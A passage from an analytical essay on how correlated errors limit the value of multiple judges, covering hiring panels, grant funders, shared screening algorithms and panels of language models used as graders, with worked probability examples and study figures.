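One remedy is to have everyone write down a verdict before anyone speaks. ERE's *The Interview Debrief Trap* (2011), an opinion piece on a recruitment website, recommends this for meetings where interviewers compare notes. It argues that the most vocal person usually sways the others, who then become too sure of the result. A manager who leads the meeting should also write down their view instead of steering the group towards it.

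The article applies Lorenz and colleagues' results on factual questions to hiring, so it isn't direct evidence about interviews. But the calculations above support its advice. Written verdicts prevent a cascade and stop hirers from copying the first speaker for fear of being wrong alone. They work for the same reason as checks by verifiers who don't know the first verdict. They help large panels and panels that must be unanimous the most. They don't improve a majority vote of three if the only problem is a cascade, but they improve it a great deal if the hirers copy out of fear.

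As with blind checks, shared causes of error remain, such as a misleading CV. A frightened hirer can also guess what colleagues will probably write, or set a stricter threshold.

A panel that never discussed its written verdicts would lose information. Suppose two hirers have slight doubts, each of which divides the odds that a candidate is suitable by 1.5, while the third has seen excellent work that multiplies the odds by 9. If the odds start even, the combined evidence makes them 4 to 1 in the candidate's favour (9 / 2.25), but a majority vote would reject the candidate. Discussion could correct this, and could also reveal a fact that only one hirer knows, such as a forged qualification.

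Cascades arise because people see verdicts without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared their model with one in which everyone can see the evidence earlier people had. In that model, a long run of contrary evidence can overturn a mistaken consensus, because each person's evidence still counts even if they went along with the crowd. A panel can get some of this benefit by collecting written verdicts, discussing the reasons, and then voting again. If it keeps the first verdicts, it can check later whether the discussion made its decisions better or worse.

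The Delphi method replaces open discussion with rounds of anonymous written estimates and feedback. Almaatouq and colleagues treat it as a way to spread influence fairly evenly, unlike unstructured discussion. They note that each approach sometimes does better, so a firm shouldn't assume that less talk is always safer.

### Funders who learn of earlier rejections

Grant funders face the same problem when an applicant has already been turned down elsewhere. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a similar example from academic publishing. A referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper becomes more inclined to reject it too, and a third referee who learns of two rejections is even more inclined to. Only rejections can cascade here, because one acceptance ends the search.

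Suppose applicants approach three funders in turn until one says yes. Half of the projects are good, and each funder's own assessment is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the funders don't know about earlier rejections, they form a polyarchy, which rejects 0.8% of good projects and funds 48.8% of bad ones. If they do know, the third funder rejects everything the first two rejected, so the group rejects 4% of good projects and funds 36% of bad ones.

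Among 1,000 projects, sharing rejections prevents 64 bad grants but denies funding to 16 good projects. Sharing is therefore worthwhile unless losing a good project is more than four times as harmful as funding a bad one. Some funders believe it is, because they expect a few outstanding projects to produce most of the benefit. The case for sharing is stronger for funders who worry more about projects that could do serious harm.

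A funder that ignores earlier rejections can do very badly. By the time projects reach the third funder, only 1 in 17 is good. If that funder assumes half are good and trusts its own assessment, 80% of its grants go to bad projects. A donor can make the same mistake by backing a project because it thinks a larger fund would have supported it, when that fund has already rejected it.

How much a rejection should count depends on the reason for it. An earlier funder may have found plagiarism, or may know that the applicant produced nothing with a previous grant. A new funder could easily miss such facts and should give them a lot of weight. But the earlier funder may also have run out of money or considered the project outside its field, and neither is evidence against the project. If two funders acted on the same rumour, their rejections count as one piece of evidence, or as none if the rumour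 was false.

Funders often can't publish their reasons, because these involve private information or would embarrass the applicant. A list of rejections without reasons would be easier to publish, but it is also the kind of record most likely to start a cascade. A new funder can reduce this risk by assessing the project before asking about its history, and then asking earlier funders in confidence what they knew as well as what they decided.

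## Hiring data up to 2026: do interviewers and employers err together?

In the examples so far, each hirer had a known error rate. Real employers seldom know theirs, so most research on hiring measures how often interviewers or employers agree rather than how often they err.

### How far interviewers agree

Psychologists measure agreement between interviewers by interrater reliability, the correlation between two interviewers' ratings of the same candidates. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) cite a 1995 review of interviews with one interviewer at a time. Reliability averaged 0.59 for highly structured interviews, which standardise the questions and scoring, and 0.37 for unstructured ones.

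Interviewers agree more when they question a candidate together. *Employment Interview Reliability* (2013), a meta-analysis of 125 estimates, found an average reliability of 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for separate interviews. Some of the extra agreement arises because everyone on a panel sees the same performance, while separate interviewers each see a different one. If a candidate is tired or misunderstands a question, the whole panel hears the same poor answer.

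To estimate how far errors are related, one also needs to know how accurate the interviewers are. Fifić and Gigerenzer cite several meta-analyses in which interview ratings had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 with later success at work. If two interviewers' ratings have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of v with performance, the parts of their ratings that performance doesn't explain have a correlation of

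(r − v²) / (1 − v²)

With v = 0.4, the correlation between errors in ratings is 0.33 for separate interviews and 0.69 for panels. This differs from ρ, which is based on whether verdicts are right or wrong.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much more interviewers help. If each rating has a correlation of v with performance and r with each other rating, the average of n ratings has a correlation of c = v√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r) with performance. If ratings and performance follow bell curves, half of all candidates are suitable, and the firm accepts the half with the best average ratings, it misjudges a share of ½ − arcsin(c)/π of the candidates.

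| | One interviewer | Three interviewers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interviews | 36.9% | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| One panel interview | 36.9% | 35.5% | 34.6% |

Multiplying the error rates of three such interviewers would give 5%. Three separate interviews reduce errors by about a tenth, and a panel of three reduces them by less than half that amount.

By the same formula, a hirer with a 20% error rate would need ratings that correlate at 0.81 with performance, well above what these meta-analyses found. The hirers in the running example are therefore unusually good. But real interviewers may be better than the correlations suggest, because managers' assessments of performance also contain errors.

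Studies that directly compare panels with single interviewers disagree. Fifić and Gigerenzer cite four meta-analyses in which accuracy seemed to improve with the number of interviewers, although one found no advantage for panels over independent individual decisions. *Panel versus individual interviews* used 204 correlations between interviews and later performance at work or in training, and found that individual interviews predicted performance better. It examined whether this was because single interviewers were more often psychologists, had more training or knew the job better, or because knowledge of the interview results had influenced the performance ratings.

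### Strict and lenient interviewers

Even colleagues hiring for the same job can have very different standards. In *The Employee Selection Interview*, Graves and Karren (1996) describe their study of 29 recruiters who were choosing customer service representatives at a large service company. The strictest recommended 6% of applicants and the most lenient 56%. The recruiters weighed five criteria, such as work experience and communication skills, in 13 different ways. Those whose decisions contradicted their own ranking of the criteria were the least effective.

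Some of this range may reflect differences between the applicants each recruiter met. But if 30% of each recruiter's applicants were suitable, the strictest recruiter must have rejected at least 80% of the suitable ones, and the most lenient must have accepted at least 37% of the unsuitable ones. If the two worked together and the firm required both to say yes, it could hire no more than 6% of applicants, the strictest recruiter's rate. If one yes were enough, it would hire at least 56%, the most lenient recruiter's rate.

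Interviewers may also disagree about what the job requires. Graves and Karren describe three nurses who had to choose someone to train the staff of a cardiac care unit. The first applicant had experience in training but not in cardiac care. The unit's manager thought the lack of cardiac experience ruled her out, while the other two liked her training experience. They discovered only afterwards that they were looking for different things, and then agreed to give both kinds of experience equal weight.

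Agreeing on criteria makes it clearer what counts as an error, but if the criteria are wrong, all three nurses will tend to be wrong about the same applicants. Similar backgrounds can also lead interviewers to make the same errors. In another hospital, nurse managers preferred applicants with their own level of education, so a panel of managers with identical degrees would probably share that preference.

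### When a second interviewer helps

In Fifić and Gigerenzer's model, each interviewer votes for 10 of 100 candidates, and the firm hires the ten with the most votes, drawing lots to break ties. An interviewer's hit rate is the share of the ten best candidates they vote for. If one interviewer has a hit rate of 0.8 and another 0.6, the pair's expected hit rate is 0.7, which is lower than the better interviewer's rate alone.

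This happens because each vote adds one half to a candidate's chance of being hired. Suppose both interviewers vote for the same four candidates. The firm hires those four, which leaves six jobs and twelve candidates with one vote each. Whatever the overlap, there are twice as many candidates with one vote as jobs left, so each of them has an even chance. A pair's expected hit rate is therefore the average of the two individual rates.

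Even a colleague who spots every good candidate the first interviewer missed doesn't help on average. The paper also claims that if such a colleague wrongly favors the same weak candidates, the hit rate drops below 0.5, but its own formula gives exactly 0.5. A firm could avoid the loss by letting the better interviewer break ties, but it would then always hire that interviewer's ten choices.

Larger groups can do better than their best member. Fifić and Gigerenzer simulated groups that always included the best interviewer, with colleagues whose hit rates were between half the best interviewer's rate and the full rate. When the best interviewer had a hit rate of 0.8, a group needed about ten people to do noticeably better, and at 0.9 it needed twenty. When the best rate was only 0.6 or 0.7 and every colleague was at least three quarters as good, three interviewers were enough. If the firm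 doesn't know who is best and picks interviewers at random, a group of three beats a single interviewer, and each further member helps.

These simulations assume independent votes. In practice, a candidate who just misses the top ten is likely to win mistaken votes from several interviewers, which would reduce the benefit of a larger group. Fifić and Gigerenzer also show that if the other interviewers choose correctly only when the best interviewer does, a group of any size can't do better than the best interviewer alone. They therefore advise against having the best interviewer train everyone else to look for the same signs.

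They also considered interviewers who make less effort in larger groups. In one version of their model, this multiplies each person's hit rate by 0.97 in a group of three but by 0.54 in a group of ten. They assumed the size of this effect rather than measuring it. They conclude that a firm expecting such shirking should use its best interviewer alone, or three interviewers if it doesn't know who is best. In their informal survey of large companies, many of them consulting firms, each candidate met between 5 and 11 interviewers.

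### Finding the best interviewer

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do You Know Who Your Best Interviewers Are?* describes a contact centre that assigned interviewers to candidates at random and recorded which hires stayed at least 90 days. The researchers counted these as "good hires" and ranked interviewers by the share of their last 50 interviews that led to one. Over the next 50, the top third made good hires in 26% of interviews and the bottom third in 12%.

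This shows that some interviewers consistently get better results, but not that they judge candidates better. An interviewer can make more good hires per interview by offering more jobs or persuading more people to accept. The researchers estimated that replacing the bottom third of interviewers with the top third would produce the same number of good hires from 19% fewer interviews and 8% fewer hires. Hires per interview would rise by about 14% (0.92 / 0.81) and the share of hires who stay by about 9% (1 / 0.92), so more than half of the improvement comes from hiring a larger share of the people interviewed.

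One interviewer in the article, Robert, rejected anyone who asked at the last minute to reschedule. His more lenient colleague Alice hired far more people, and they were just as good as his hires. Robert's rule seems to have been too cautious and to have caused false rejections, which he noticed only because he could compare his results with hers.

### Where the 16% and 6% come from

The Association for Psychological Science was describing an experiment from a 2016 blog post by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, when it reported that three reviewers cut wrong choices from 16% to 6%. In the experiment, 398 people rated four imaginary candidates' answers to a single question, which asked about a time when the candidate had used their initiative to resolve a difficult situation.

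The researchers simulated groups of reviewers on a computer. They drew 1,000 combinations of one to seven reviewers, pooled their ratings, and calculated how often each size of group picked the best candidate. With five reviewers, the error rate fell to 1%. When the researchers artificially increased the disagreement between reviewers, a single reviewer was wrong a third of the time and a group of three 15% of the time. In choosing between the second- and third-best answers, which were very similar, a single reviewer did no better than chance.

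The 6% is close to the 6.9% that the majority formula gives, but this is weak evidence that real interviewers err independently. The post describes no measure of the candidates' quality other than the reviewers' ratings, so the experiment shows how closely small groups agree with the whole crowd, not how often they are right. If all 398 people liked a polished answer from someone who would be bad at the job, a group that chose that person would count as correct. Also, because the reviewers were drawn at random from the same crowd, their differences from the crowd's opinion were nearly independent by design.

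Pooling ratings also differs from voting. With a single-reviewer error rate of 16%, a majority vote of five independent reviewers would be wrong 3.2% of the time, compared with 1% for pooled ratings in the simulation. Voting discards information about how much better one answer is than another. The Behavioural Insights Team settled on three reviewers for its own recruitment software, which adds a fourth when the three disagree a lot.

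### Google's committees

At Google, a hiring manager can reject any candidate but can't approve one alone. A committee of four or five people reviews the candidate's CV, interview questions, interviewers' feedback and other documents. One reason for using a committee is that a manager who urgently needs to fill a post may settle for a weak candidate. The committee members have no such deadline, so they are less likely to err for the same reason.

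Hiring committee members share the same documents. Google recommends giving every member the same information because groups decide better when information is evenly distributed. But if the interviewers all misread a candidate, the whole committee reads the same misleading feedback, and adding members can't correct it, as with jurors who hear the same evidence. The committee can discuss the quality of the feedback and put a candidate on hold to collect more, which may help if someone notices the problem.

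The process also lets any of several people stop a hire. If a manager and a committee each had an error rate of 20% and erred independently, requiring both to approve would reduce false hires to 4% but raise false rejections to 36%. Google cites general research on groups to support its use of committees but gives no figures comparing the committees' hires with those of managers who decide alone.

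A better-known figure is that four interviews let Google predict with 86% confidence whether to hire someone. According to Red Seal Recruiting, a recruitment firm, Google's analysts wanted to know how many interviews it took to predict whether a candidate would receive an offer. If so, the 86% measures how well four interviews predict Google's own decision, which may be wrong. The interviews also influence that decision, so some agreement is inevitable.

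### When employers use the same algorithm

Employers' mistakes can be related even if their staff never meet. In an **algorithmic monoculture**, many employers use the same screening software, or similar software built from similar data. They may then all reject an applicant whom the software misjudges.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lower the average quality of the people hired. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

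Suppose three candidates would bring in yearly sales of 200, 100 and 0. A firm's own staff rank them correctly half the time and in random order otherwise, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time. The average sales per hire are then:

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 127.1 | 127.1 |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 129.5 | 126.2 |
| Both use the algorithm | 126.5 | 126.5 |

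Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, both end up worse off than if neither had. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second must take the second name on the list. If the ranking is badly wrong, the error affects both hires. A separate ranking gives the second firm a chance to find a good candidate the first one overlooked.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first candidate is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because the competitor is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

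The theorem shows that harm can occur, but not that it is common. In the example, the loss is only about half a percent, and if the algorithm ranked the candidates correctly 55% of the time, both firms would gain from using it. To tell whether real algorithms do harm, one would need to know how accurate they are and how many employers share them.

### Four million applications through one vendor

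*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, uses data on real algorithms from the vendor pymetrics. The data cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommends some applicants, and on average 41.8% of applications get no recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections because employers who receive thousands of applications are unlikely to consider them further.

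Different employers' models often use the same evidence about a person. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone plays badly because of a headache, every employer's model may therefore use the same poor results. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant who failed such a model at one firm would automatically fail it at another. But few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the overlap came from different models.

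To find out how often one person would be rejected everywhere by chance, the researchers used this baseline:

P(all k positions reject) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

Here s₁ is the share of applicants whom the first position's model recommends, s₂ is the share for the second, and so on. The researchers calculated this product for the positions each person had applied to and averaged the results. The hirers' 1 in 125 was calculated the same way, but with error rates instead of rejection rates.

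Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would be about 3.1% and 0.02%. The study's own baseline depends on which positions people applied to, but the observed rate was higher than that baseline for every number of applications. If the chance of rejection varies between applicants according to a beta distribution, a correlation of about 0.22 between any two positions' rejections would be enough to produce the 10%.

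About 84% of people in the data applied only once, 35,712 applied to four positions, and just 522 applied to ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those with many applications may include an unusually large share of unsuccessful applicants. This could raise the share of people rejected every time, even if each decision were independent.

A simulation avoids this second problem. The researchers ran 495 models on the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then drew positions at random from those sought by people with overlapping applications. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

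That 0.1% is an average, and some people would need many more applications. If the least successful person applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, all 25 would reject them about 6% of the time.

The study also examined racial disparities. US guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, which is within the guideline. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the selection rate fell below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants in about 11% of positions and for Asian applicants in 5%. Averaging over positions hid these disparities, much as an average error rate can hide a group of candidates whom most hirers misjudge.

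### The fictitious applicants

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large US firms. The firms contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Counting no contact as a rejection, Bommasani and colleagues found that the rate of total rejection was consistent with the rate expected if firms decided independently (p = 0.69).

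| | Four applications | Ten applications |
|---|---|---|
| **Real applicants, one vendor** | 35,712 | 522 |
| Rejected everywhere | 10% | 4% |
| Expected if each position rejected 41.8% independently | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| **Fictitious applicants, 108 firms** | 318 | 124 |
| Rejected everywhere | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Expected if decisions were independent | 33.3% | 6.4% |

The researchers suggest that the excess in the vendor's data may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The experiment can't show this, because its design removed most of the reasons separate firms might reject the same person.

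Kline and colleagues wanted to measure discrimination, so they made the applicants about equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age, which they assigned at random. They also never sent the same complete application to several firms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated applications as coming from one person if they had the same name and matched on details such as age group, degree and club membership. The work histories could still differ, because Kline and colleagues gave each applicant previous jobs near the vacancy. A fictitious person could have had a strong history at one firm and a weak one at another, even if all 108 firms had judged work histories in the same way.

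Some of the firms required personality tests or other assessments, and Kline and colleagues gave their fictitious applicants answers that were certain to pass. So none of these applicants could fail the tests at one firm after another, as a real person with poor results might and as pymetrics applicants did.

Rejections can also look independent in this test even when every firm disadvantages the same people. The firms contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. If every firm had these rates and decided independently within each group, ten firms would unanimously reject 5.6% of the white-named applicants and 7.3% of the Black-named ones. The overall rate would be 6.4%, the same as the baseline to one decimal place.

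Researchers could make a fairer comparison by sending identical applications, with the same work history and test results, both to firms that share a vendor and to firms that screen separately.

### Rejection is not the same as error

Even with such a comparison, we wouldn't know how many rejections were mistakes, because accurate firms also reject the same unsuitable people. Suppose 8% of applicants suit none of the positions and every model correctly rejects them, while each position independently rejects about 37% of the remaining 92%. Each position then rejects about 42% of all applicants, and about 10% of people who apply to four positions are rejected by all of them. These rates match the vendor's data, even though the example includes no shared errors.

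For ten applications, the same example predicts 8%, but the observed figure was 4%, though people who apply ten times may differ from those who apply four times. None of the fictitious applicants was unsuitable for every job, which may be partly why their rejections matched the baseline.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality or of the models' accuracy, and so couldn't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done well. One of them, Sarah Bana, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper had "no causal evidence". Their summary on Stanford HAI's website, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes further and describes the paper as showing that the tools increase racial bias and shut the same people out of jobs. The data show that one vendor's models tend to reject the same people more often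 than independent decisions would, but not how often those people would have been good employees or whether human recruiters would have rejected them too.

Bana recommends that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the algorithm and see how they fare. This would let a firm measure its false rejections. If two firms did this with applicants they had in common, they could also measure joint errors. If each firm wrongly rejected 20% of suitable applicants and their errors were independent, both would reject about 20 of the same 500 suitable applicants. A much higher number would be evidence that the firms make the same mistakes.

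## From 2024: language models voting in panels

Researchers often use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to mark other models' answers because people can't mark enough of them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and gave every answer four scores, more than 10,000 in total. Experts couldn't provide that many, so the study averaged the scores of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a check against 300 expert scores, this jury generally agreed with the experts but was consistently stricter.

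Such panels also let researchers measure shared error unusually precisely. Unlike employers, researchers can give every model the same thousand questions, with known answers, and count how often all the models are wrong. The models usually don't see each other's answers, in which case copying and fear of disagreeing with the group can't explain any overlap in their errors.

### The case for a mixed panel

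In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large model as judge with several smaller models from different companies, because a single judge tends to favour its own answers and the largest models were expensive. In their panel, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 voted on whether an answer was right. The researchers measured agreement with human markers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On three sets of questions the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 and cost more than seven times as much.

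Voting accounted for little of this advantage. Haiku alone scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, slightly better than the panel on the third set. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel was more clearly useful against favouritism. On one test it marked every model too generously or too harshly by a similar amount (a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points), while GPT-3.5's bias varied much more from model to model (6.1 points).

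### When two models are both wrong

A mixed panel helps most if models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

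This measure differs from the error correlation ρ because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because if one wrong option is tempting, two people who err independently will often both pick it.

Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. According to the study's regression for the 71 models, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would share about 74% of their wrong answers.

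Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. They simulated 20 firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if every firm ranked applicants at random. Part of the difference arose because firms could pick the same model, and part because accurate models reject the same unsuitable people.

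### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ itself. He asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number, that makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, or about 1 in 20, whereas multiplying their error rates gives about 1 in 25,000. All nine were right on 290 pairs, ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

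The majority was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where the judges made the same kinds of mistakes independently, it was right about 94% of the time. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. All nine judges were also wrong on another 22 pairs, but they did not all choose the same wrong label.

Kohli repeated the test with other questions:

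| Task | Best judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent votes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| The same task with other sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

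Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges added only 0.2 percentage points on the first task.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

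The other judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures may be out of date. But more accurate models have been found to share more of their mistakes, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to err independently.

Adding more judges hardly helps at such correlations. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on Kohli's first three tasks and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. When they compared the panel's split of votes with the split among the hundred human labellers, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. The effective number therefore depends on whether the panel is used to find the most common answer or to show how people disagree.

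Several verdicts can even be worth barely more than one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of three language-model trading signals, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent signals. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one signal alone. A majority of independent signals would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### Difficult questions or similar models?

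Kohli's 94% already allows for some shared difficulty. He sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, estimated how often each judge made each kind of mistake within each group, and simulated independent votes with those rates. This allowance explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulated and actual accuracy, or 13.5% with ten groups.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs in the same group, which kept the effect of the grouping but removed any other connection between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

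Most of the overlap therefore has a cause other than the kind of difficulty that makes people disagree. But a sentence can be easy for people and hard for every model, and the groups would not show this. Cournot's categories of trials had the same weakness, while Eckhardt and Lee's model would count all the overlap as difficulty. We can't tell from Kohli's results how much of the overlap comes from features of the questions that make them hard for any language model and how much comes from tendencies that these nine happen to share.

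The panel's verdict is wrong whether the models err because of a shared habit or because the question is hard for all of them, but the remedy may differ. Adding a model with different training could correct a shared habit but might not help with a question that is hard for all models.

The answer key may also account for some of the shared errors. For the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these answers may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. When the key is mistaken, every judge who answers correctly is marked wrong. However, the comparison of chatbot answers didn't rely on a vote among labellers, and its error correlation was even higher, at 0.44.

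### Better than the average member, worse than the best

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

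The majority vote was more accurate than eleven of the 15 models and less accurate than four. It made over a third fewer errors than the average model, whose accuracy was 74.6%. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true when the vote is compared with the best model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The correct answer is also of no use unless someone can identify it among the others.

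All 15 models answered the same five questions wrong, or about 1 in every 61 questions. Multiplying their error rates gives about 1 in 3 billion. The questions may explain these failures. One referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid.

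A vote can correct the best member's errors, but it can also overrule that member when they are right. Suppose one hirer misjudges 100 of 1,000 candidates and two colleagues each misjudge 200. If their errors are independent, the two colleagues correct the best hirer on 64 candidates and wrongly overrule that hirer on 36. The majority then misjudges 72 candidates, fewer than the best hirer's 100.

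Now suppose their errors overlap. Both colleagues are right on only 20 of the best hirer's 100 mistakes, and both are wrong on 80 of the candidates whom the best hirer judges correctly. The majority then misjudges 160 candidates, which is slightly better than the average hirer's 167 but much worse than the best hirer's 100. The colleagues can't correct the best hirer on hard cases that they also get wrong, and they can outvote the best hirer when they share a mistake of their own.

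The benefit is also small when all the members are good but make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible jury of three from five strong judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone, and used three times as much computation. Having the models debate made their judgements worse.

Choosing the best member requires a test with known answers, and the best on one task may not be the best on another. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B came first on the first task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The 305 legal questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than every other model, but not to rank the next three. A panel is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust. Someone with a few hundred suitable test questions may do better by testing the models and using the best one.

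### When voting helps

Voting works well against slips that don't repeat. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models solved 74.2% of school mathematics problems when they reasoned through each one once. Taking the most common of several answers from the same model raised this to 80.8%. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so random slips tend to produce different ones, and the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

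The vote still fails when most attempts make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the step where the solutions diverge and has a model judge the reasoning on each side. When the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, this system found the right answer for 65% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set of competition problems. Over all problems, including those where the majority was already right, the gain over a plain majority vote averaged about 3 percentage points.

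### Choosing models for diversity

If errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can be a better addition, like the less accurate third hirer in the example based on Hogarth's work. Turkmen and colleagues chose models one at a time, based on how much information each added to the answers of those already chosen. On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so adding four more helped only slightly.

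Favouring models that answer differently can backfire. Another method in the same study rewarded accuracy but penalised any similarity between answers, including correct ones. Its first three choices included two of the weakest models, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges. In every test, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the one made up of the most accurate judges. Replacing one or two strong but similar judges with judges ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy was enough to increase diversity and raise the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But the researchers chose and scored these panels on the same questions, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new questions.

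In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to measure diversity without an answer key. They collected 38 models' replies to ordinary chat prompts and compressed them in pairs, much as a computer compresses files. Two replies with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than two with different patterns. They then removed the part of the similarity that came from the length of the replies or the characters they contained.

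They used this measure to select the 200 most diverse of 501,942 groups of five, and compared them with other groups of equal ability on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others (a difference of 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 2.17). The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three members agreed, so the group gave no answer.

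The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but diversity removed only about a tenth of the errors. When at least four members had to agree, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers mainly because they answered fewer questions.

Tieman and Markou also compared the diverse groups with their own members:

| Who answers | Correct answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 |
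| Majority of five | 72.4 |
| Most common answer among the five | 78.1 |
| Best member | 84.7 |

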